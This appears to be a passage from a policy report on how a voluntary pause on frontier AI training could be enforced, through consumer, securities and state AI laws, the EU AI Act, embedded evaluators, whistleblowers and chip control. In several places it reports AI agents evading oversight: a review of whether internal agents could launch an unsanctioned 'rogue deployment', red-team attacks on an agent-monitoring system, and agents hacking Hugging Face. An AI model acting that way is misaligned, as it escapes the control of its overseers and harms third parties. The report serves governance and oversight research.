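1. The company makes a statement, or leaves something out, in a way that is likely to mislead.
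2. The statement would mislead customers who were acting reasonably.
3. The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what customers buy or do.

The commission doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money.

If the company sincerely intended to pause when it made the January announcement, the announcement was not false. But if the company still states on its website in March that training is on hold, that is a false statement about the present, and a reasonable customer would believe it. The company's best defense is that the statement was not material, because people choose a chatbot for its answers and not for what its maker is training. But the commission presumes that express claims are material, and a company that advertises its caution to win customers would have trouble arguing that they don't care about it.

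The company might also object that its statements about the pause were part of a public debate, not advertising. Nike made this argument when a Californian sued it over its statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that the statements were commercial speech, which the state could regulate if they were misleading. The case settled before any court decided whether they were misleading.

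A promise as vague as "pacing the frontier" is much harder for the commission to enforce. It is also hard to enforce a promise that the company has since revised. The company could delete the announcement in February, publish a new policy and start training the following week. In 2004, the commission did take action against Gateway Learning, the seller of Hooked on Phonics, for changing its privacy policy and then renting out data it had collected under the old one. Customers had provided that data in reliance on the original policy. The nearest equivalent for a pause would be someone who bought an annual subscription in January because of the announcement.

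Even a successful case would probably end in an order not to mislead the public about training. The company could comply by announcing that the pause was over. The commission generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court took away its main method of recovering customers' money in court. But a company that violates a commission order can owe more than $50,000 per violation, and Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated a 2012 privacy order.

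The commission has sometimes made companies delete models. In 2021, it required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to destroy facial recognition models built with pictures from customers it had misled. The company in the example took nothing from customers to build its new model, so a demand to delete it would be harder to justify.

Customers can't sue under section 5, but most states have similar laws that their attorneys general can enforce, and some let customers sue too. California's law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. A subscriber could say that they paid for a service from a company that had paused, but received something else. The companies could then face these suits as well as suits from other customers for slowing down, as in *Buist*.

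### Statements to investors

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that the registration statement the company filed before selling shares to the public has more than 90 pages of risk disclosures. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes one of these disclosures, which warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

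If a registration statement contains a materially false statement, people who bought the shares can sue under section 11 of the Securities Act without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Later statements fall under Rule 10b-5, which also applies to sales of shares in private companies such as OpenAI. Investors suing under that rule must prove that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, that they relied on the statement, and that it cost them money. The Securities and Exchange Commission can sue without showing that any investor lost money.

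A six-month pause would be material at a company whose value depends on its next model. The investors most likely to have lost money are those who sold shares between March and July, expecting the company to fall behind. The plaintiffs in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a leading Supreme Court case on securities fraud, were also sellers. Basic had denied that it was in merger talks, and they sold their shares before the merger and missed the higher price. If investors sold $20 billion of the AI company's shares at prices about 5 percent too low, they would lose roughly $1 billion. That is a large sum even for a frontier developer, but about half the $2 billion gain in the earlier example of cheating.

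Staying silent would be safer for the company than lying. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a pure omission does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements. Secret training would therefore not violate that part of the rule if the company had never mentioned a pause. If it kept telling investors about its pause while training, those statements would be false or misleading.

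Broad statements of principle are harder to sue over. In 2017, a federal appeals court rejected a suit against Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had violated an ethics code the company publicly promoted. The court considered the code aspirational. Google featured its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) points out that the words were not legally binding.

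Anthropic's filing gives investors little to enforce on this subject. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the company will admit embedded evaluators even if no other company does, but will pace development only if the whole industry does. Anthropic announced its 14-day wait and its pretraining delay after its shares began trading, so Rule 10b-5 is the relevant provision for those statements. Federal law protects many forecasts that come with adequate warnings, but not forecasts made in an initial public offering. A company that says it "expects" to pause until July is therefore better protected than one that says it has paused.

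Investors who win in court get money. The SEC can also seek penalties and ban executives from running public companies. But it polices what companies tell investors, so a company that promptly disclosed its March training run would face little risk of SEC action.

### Anthropic's directors and its trust

A company's own directors can stop a training run without asking a court. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public benefit. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce this balance. In a listed company, the plaintiffs must together own 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the $1.5 trillion valuation Reuters expected for Anthropic, 2 percent would be worth $30 billion, so the $2 million threshold would apply, making a suit feasible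 for many investors.

Winning would be much harder. Directors meet the duty if they make an informed decision, have no conflict of interest, and choose something a sensible person could approve. Anthropic's directors could argue that they allowed the larger run so that careless rivals would not take the lead. A judge who disagreed would probably still let the decision stand.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more direct control, because it holds a single share that lets it appoint and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The Trust is an independent body with five seats, one of which was vacant in October. Another single share, held by a company owned by the seven founders, carries 50.1 percent of the vote on nearly everything else, including the election of the other three directors. Public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote, according to the filing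 quoted in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

In the example, the trustees could replace directors until a majority was willing to order the chief executive to stop the run. But their majority is less secure than it looks. One of their four seats belongs to a "designated" director. If the trust picks a new person for that seat, or removes the current one without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. One member of that committee is Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, as Reuters reports in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

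The trust and the founders can therefore each count on three seats, and in a serious dispute the employees could decide who holds the seventh. Mowshowitz writes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The employees also own a lot of stock, although a public promise broken in secret might well turn them against the founders.

In October, one of the trust's four board seats was empty, leaving three directors on each side. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that under the company's charter before the share offering, the chief executive could break a tied vote. If the board had split evenly over a training run, the chief executive would have had the deciding vote.

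The trustees also have no known duty to act if the company breaks a pause. The agreement that governs the trust was not public. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust could block major decisions under undisclosed terms. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model.

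Shareholders have also had a way around the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes an original design in which a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, though the required majority grew over time. Legal power over a board may not be enough anyway. OpenAI's board used its undisputed authority to fire Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days after employees revolted and investors applied pressure.

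### OpenAI and the attorneys general

OpenAI began as a charity, so its assets must serve its charitable purpose. State attorneys general enforce that duty on the public's behalf. When OpenAI moved its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, agreed not to object if it met certain conditions:

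- The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company.
- On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' profits.
- A Safety and Security Committee within the nonprofit can require changes to safety procedures, and can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

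The third condition gives outsiders an unusually specific term to enforce. If OpenAI were the company in the example, the committee could keep the new model from customers. But the committee's express power to halt applies to releases, and OpenAI could train the model and use it internally without releasing it. An attorney general who wanted to stop the training run would have to persuade a court that the run violated another condition or the charity's mission. Proving that OpenAI broke its promise to pause wouldn't be enough, because the pause isn't one of the conditions.

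The committee also depends on people who may have divided loyalties. Many of the foundation's directors sit on the company's board too, and Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, is a nonvoting observer on the company's board.

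The attorneys general could also relax the conditions. One expert told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might ask them to if its structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price. Google and Meta are ordinary corporations, so they have no comparable charity or trust backing their promises.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, California's frontier AI transparency law, comes closest to turning a company's own safety rules into legal duties. It covers developers that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a total that includes later rounds of training. Most of its duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

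These large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and regularly give the state a summary of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the approach as letting companies design their own practices while giving the government ways to check them.

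If the company in the example put its pause in the framework, the March run would break state law. If the pause appeared only in a press release, California's attorney general would have to rely on another provision, which bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. That provision could cover a claim to be pausing for safety. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which might protect the January announcement but is unlikely to protect a repetition of it in April.

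The company could also remove the pause from its framework. SB 53 lets a developer publish a major revision up to 30 days after making it, so the company could make the change on March 1, start training on March 2 and tell the public at the end of the month. It would have to publish a justification, but the state has no power to reject it.

Only the attorney general can sue for violations of these duties, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Even if a court counted each day of a 100-day training run as a separate violation, which is far from certain, the company would owe at most $100 million. SB 53 does not authorize a court to stop a run, though the attorney general might seek an injunction under California's general law against unlawful business practices.

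*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by technology companies weakened the bill before it passed. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the law's incident rules did not cover the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Most of the incidents that developers must report involve death, injury or a catastrophe, and the hack caused none of these.

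California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53 so far. In February 2026, the watchdog group the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the group had misread the framework. Companies that write their own rules have an advantage in disputes over what those rules mean.

### New York's RAISE Act and federal preemption

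New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027, the day of the company's announcement. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to resemble SB 53. The act uses SB 53's thresholds for computing power and revenue and, like SB 53, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They must report safety incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's usual one, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also passed a frontier law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, compares all three.

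Federal law can override, or preempt, all three. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the state laws remain in force unless Congress or a court overrides them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

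A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act would, for three years, preempt state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Nobody had formally introduced it when Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) described it in December. If Congress passed it as written, the company could probably no longer face a case under SB 53 or the RAISE Act for breaking its framework. General state laws against deception would probably survive, because they don't single out AI development.

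Preemption would matter more if states started to regulate the speed of development directly. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that California legislators introduced several bills on December 7, including SB 27, which would limit the compute that companies use for AI research and delay the use of new models in that research, and SB 11, which would impose a moratorium. Under SB 27, the government would set the pace, so a company's own promises would matter much less.

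### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act applies to general-purpose models offered in Europe, wherever they are trained. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose "systemic risk", and it requires their developers to test them, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The risks include cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

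The act states these duties in general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 fills in the details. A company that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the act, while other companies must show this in some other way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. As in the Seoul commitments, signatories set their own limits on acceptable risk and agree to continue developing a model only if its risks are within those limits. Under the code, however, the Commission can review the company's judgment.

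The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), and require a company to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93). Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that the Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

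Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. At that rate, annual revenue would be about $67 billion and the maximum fine about $2 billion. That fine is far more than either state could collect, and it equals the gain in the earlier example of cheating. With a 50 percent chance of detection, it would have to be twice as large to deter cheating.

A public promise to pause creates no duty under the AI Act, so the Commission could not fine the company simply for breaking it. Hiding the training run could still violate the act, because developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the systemic risk threshold, which a larger frontier model would easily do. If the Commission asked what the company had trained since January, a false answer could itself lead to a fine. The Commission could also keep the finished model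 off the European market. It would have much less leverage if the company planned to use the model only inside its American laboratories, because the act mainly covers models that reach Europe.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for developers of models that pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing. The Commission does not appear to have fined a developer or withdrawn a model under these powers yet.

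Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company's blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. That would matter for enforcing a pause, because a company that secretly breaks one has every reason not to disclose it.

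## Monitoring by industry bodies, outside evaluators and whistleblowers

In industry monitoring, AI companies' own staff, their trade associations or outsiders they have agreed to admit check what the companies are doing. This needs no new law. Staff could know about a secret training run within days, while a regulator that learns about a hack from the company's blog post would probably learn about the run late, if at all.

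Monitoring a company means gathering information about it, which is a separate part of enforcement from judging its conduct or punishing it. The AI industry's present arrangements mostly gather information. Some also provide an expert opinion, but none can impose a penalty.

### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, six days after Amodei's September essay. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had also started. Anthropic is working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and has held early talks with others, including Hugging Face. METR's team has six people and uses Anthropic's equipment and offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

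According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can observe models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and talk directly to employees. They would almost certainly notice a months-long pretraining run, but a team of six could easily miss a small experiment. No standards exist yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report it.

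*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require METR to remove some sensitive information. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them.

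In a pause, this rule could keep the evidence of a breach from being published, because Anthropic gives compute and training information as examples of what is too commercially sensitive to publish. An agreement could solve this by guaranteeing evaluators the right to publish one statement, which the company can't redact, on whether it has stayed within the limit.

Anthropic itself pays Accenture, its outside evaluator. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Anthropic thinks the money should come from pooled or government funds, which don't exist yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture's annual revenue is around $70 billion, so it could survive losing Anthropic's business, but the managers of the contract would still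 have a reason to keep Anthropic happy.

METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, though it uses a significant amount of free access to the companies' models. Donors committed about $71 million to METR in the six months before mid-August, according to its *Updates*. Even so, Häggström's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement that METR and other independent groups "feel woefully under-resourced" compared with the scale and pace of AI development.

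Evaluators can depend on AI companies through social ties as well as money. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, partly because METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't ask its supervisors to leave. Amodei's proposed legislation would require embedded evaluators. Until it passes, Anthropic's main reason not to eject METR is that customers, investors and its own staff would want an explanation.

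OpenAI also promised in September to admit evaluators. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. The test was useful, but it covered one system and involved much narrower access than Anthropic has granted.

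Companies have a legitimate reason to limit access, since every outsider who holds their secrets is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys to public AI models in March and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information in either case. According to METR's account of its confidentiality rules (METR, 2026), it restricts details of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who discuss them by codename.

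### What outside reviews have found

The broadest outside assessment so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR assessed whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited written reasoning, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored the models. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against efforts to stop it. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

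The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But any of them could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the release of its own information. Under the same terms during a pause, a company could admit monitors, withdraw unannounced and then start training. METR also acknowledged that its need for good working relationships affected its decisions. It objected to redactions only when they seemed important, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It stood by its conclusions, but wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

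METR's reviews of Anthropic come closer to checking what a company says. Anthropic's own report of August 2026 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this rating with eight main claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

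Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's answer, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on October 20. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

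The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, under an arrangement that predated METR's embedded access. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks before publication.

Greater access led to a sharper disagreement in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. This resembles a dispute over a breach, since a company and an outsider disagree about whether the company has reached a threshold it set for itself. Anthropic doesn't have to accept METR's published view, but criticism can still have an effect. In May, METR (2026) found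 that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise it.

The August report also disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations with its models, about 133 million in all. METR's published reviews during those months concerned other risks, so METR had no particular reason to find the gap. But Anthropic had publicly announced this safeguard, and the public learned that it had been incomplete for eleven months only because the company reported it.

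In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's technical staff writing in a personal capacity, argues that talk of auditing is premature because companies don't make structured, standardized safety claims that an outsider could cleanly verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Her objection applies less to a cap on compute, which an evaluator can check without determining how dangerous a model is.

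### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum funds safety research, publishes recommended practices and gives its members a place to discuss them. In March 2025, it announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. For example, a company that discovers a way around its model's safeguards can warn the others before criminals try it on their models.

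Members gain from that kind of sharing because each learns how to protect its own products, but reporting their own breaches of a pause would only harm them. The Forum doesn't inspect its members' laboratories or rule on whether they have kept their promises, and it has no schedule of penalties. Its funding and leadership also come from the companies it would have to judge. It could host the technical work on a common format for compute records, but punishing members that trained too fast would raise the antitrust problems of a pause agreement. Even a stricter Forum would have needed a separate way to bind xAI, which was not among those six members.

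### Whistleblowers

A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing to someone able to act on it or make it public. A frontier training run involves many people, which makes it hard to keep secret. If *n* employees know about a forbidden run and each has an independent chance *r* of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is

*p* = 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

With 200 such employees and a 1 percent chance for each, *p* is about 87 percent. With 20, it is about 18 percent. For a company that would gain $2 billion by cheating, that drop from 200 employees to 20 raises the penalty needed to deter it from about $2.3 billion to $11 billion. These figures somewhat overstate how well whistleblowing works, because colleagues' decisions aren't independent. They hear the same justifications from managers, own stock in the same company and see what happens to the first person who speaks up. The number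 who know will also shrink as AI systems take over more of the work.

The AI Futures Project suggests interviewing employees. This could reveal more than waiting for whistleblowers, because a person who would never approach a regulator may still answer a direct question truthfully. An agreement could require each company to give the monitor a list of staff with access to its training systems, and the monitor would choose people from the list to interview in private.

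American law protects whistleblowers mainly when they report illegal conduct, and breaking a voluntary pause may be legal. Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies raised this problem in a 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. OpenAI had also threatened in its exit agreements to take away departing employees' vested shares if they criticized the company. It dropped those terms after the press exposed them.

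California's SB 53 protects some whistleblowers at AI companies. A developer may not retaliate against employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel. If a company had written its pause into its safety framework, an employee on the risk team could report a secret training run as a violation, with protection from retaliation. These provisions give less protection to an engineer who works only on training, and they don't cover leaks to journalists. Workers in the European Union can report breaches of the AI Act under EU whistleblower rules, but many people who train American frontier models work in the United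 States.

Federal securities law pays whistleblowers as well as protecting them. If a company lies to investors about a pause, a person whose original information leads to a successful case can receive 10 to 30 percent of what the Securities and Exchange Commission collects, provided the penalties exceed $1 million. If the commission collected $1 billion, the award would be $100 million to $300 million, enough to outweigh most employees' worries about the value of their shares. A pause agreement could also offer its own reward, paid from money the signatories had deposited in advance.

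### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press.

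The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public accounts don't establish who is right. OpenAI may have had a genuine rule about confidential information and still applied it too harshly. Either way, employees at other companies may now hesitate before answering an evaluator's questions. A monitor needs those answers to know which records to request, so an agreement would need to state what staff may tell the monitor and forbid their employer from punishing them for sharing it. SB 53 wouldn't clearly protect a conversation with METR, which is neither a government authority nor part of the employee's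 company.

### The argument for self-policing

Supporters of self-policing can point to its speed. METR's team was working inside Anthropic within five weeks of Amodei's essay, while the European Commission could not enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models until more than five years after it proposed the Act. A private agreement needs no vote in Congress, and companies can change its technical limits in a week when a new training method makes the old ones useless. Industry experts also know where to look for a hidden training run, and few governments can hire many people with those skills. Companies may also be more open with a trusted reviewer than with an agency that could fine them.

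A company can leave a voluntary arrangement as fast as it joined. Expertise helps an evaluator detect a breach but doesn't make the company stop. Companies may also be frank with reviewers partly because the reviewers have no power over them, and could become more guarded once a bad report had consequences. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Rugaber and colleagues interviewed about the Accord, thinks only legal liability, regulation and a change in the dynamics of the race can reduce the harm. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was also skeptical of putting so much faith in self-policing.

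Self-policing has a long record in other dangerous industries. Chemical manufacturing and nuclear power both adopted it after disasters, with very different results.

### Responsible Care

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a program of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt. In its early years, companies assessed their own progress. The program did not require independent inspections, and the association did not expel members that fell short.

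Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed about 3,600 American facilities owned by some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using emissions data the facilities had to report to the federal government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with those expected for its size and line of business. Companies with dirtier facilities were more likely to belong to the program. Members improved no faster than nonmembers, and in some estimates they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can join for the reputation and leave the work to others.

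The companies chose whether to join, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment would be. A 2013 study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reached a similar result on pollution with a different statistical method, finding that members' plants emitted about 16 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants. But their companion study estimated that the program had reduced accidents by about 69 percent. A likely reason for the difference is that an accident damages the company's own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbors. An AI company would also have its own reasons to stop rogue agents from wrecking its systems, but fewer reasons to give up a lead for everyone else's safety.

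### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American electric utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO, in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Every company that operates a commercial reactor in the country is a member. Roughly every two years, a team that includes engineers from other utilities spends about two weeks inspecting each plant, and INPO grades the plant. The grades are confidential, but at a private annual meeting chief executives learn how their plants compare with others.

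INPO's president told the commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 that a typical plant in the early 1980s had shut down automatically about seven times a year. By 2010, the typical number was zero. No group of American plants remained outside INPO for comparison, and federal regulation became stricter over the same period, so these figures can't show how much of the improvement INPO caused.

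The political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO through interviews and its internal documents for *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). One of his cases was the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, whose management INPO had criticized for years without getting the problems fixed. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the utility's board a severe assessment, and the top executives left. INPO's criticism became much harder to ignore once the regulator had closed the plant.

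Insurance gives utilities a financial stake in each other's safety. The industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, every operator must also help pay for a major accident at any operator's plant, with a maximum contribution of more than $150 million per reactor.

| Condition | Responsible Care, 1990s | INPO | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
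|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders inspect members | Not required | About every two years | Continuously at Anthropic, less elsewhere |
| A regulator can halt dangerous operations | Partly, under other laws | Yes | No federal power to halt training |
| Insurance costs reflect inspections | No | Yes | No industry-wide system |
| One company's disaster hurts the others | To some extent | Severely | Probably |
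| Members compete directly | Yes | Very little at first | Intensely |

Frontier AI shares some of the conditions that helped INPO. There are so few leading developers that their chief executives could meet in one room, and a catastrophe at one company would probably lead to regulation of them all. The hacking of Hugging Face has already damaged public trust in companies that had no part in it.

But utilities in the 1980s mostly served separate regions, so their engineers could inspect each other's reactors without helping a competitor. Anthropic would not let OpenAI's engineers inspect its training code, so AI companies need outside inspectors such as METR. A nuclear utility gained little when a neighboring plant shut down, whereas an AI company can take customers from a rival that pauses. INPO's standards also mostly helped plants run more reliably and earn more money. Better safeguards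 can do the same for an AI company, but a pause means delaying its next product.

An insurer could put some pressure on developers to keep to the pause by charging more, or refusing coverage, when an embedded evaluator reported a breach. Developers would still need a reason to buy the insurance, because no federal law requires an AI company to insure a training run. A nuclear operator, by contrast, has to carry liability coverage to keep its federal license.

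## Control of chips and data centers

Anthropic needs tens of thousands of specialized chips to train a frontier model, and it has to buy or rent them from other companies. Anyone who could count those chips, see roughly what they were doing and cut off access to them would have more power over a developer than an outside evaluator has, because Anthropic can ask its evaluators to leave.

Yonadav Shavit set out an early version of this idea in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). In his scheme, chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model being trained, and the developer gives inspectors a record of the whole training run. The inspectors then repeat small parts of it to see whether they get the same snapshots. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues gave four reasons for regulating AI through compute: large data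 centers are hard to hide, suppliers can withhold chips, inspectors can count chips, and very few companies make them.

The supply chain for advanced chips is still very concentrated. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all the most advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory that goes with them.

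### How much compute a training run uses

The size of a run is the number of chips times each chip's useful speed times the length of the run. The useful speed is the chip's maximum speed multiplied by the share in use, which is below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Take a company that trains on 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, and the company achieves 40 percent of that, the total is

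100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.78 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

This is about 31 times the threshold in the EU's AI Act and three times the one in California's and New York's laws.

| Threshold | Where it appears | Time for this cluster to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California and New York laws; the revoked federal order of 2023 | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Two proposed international agreements | 290 days |

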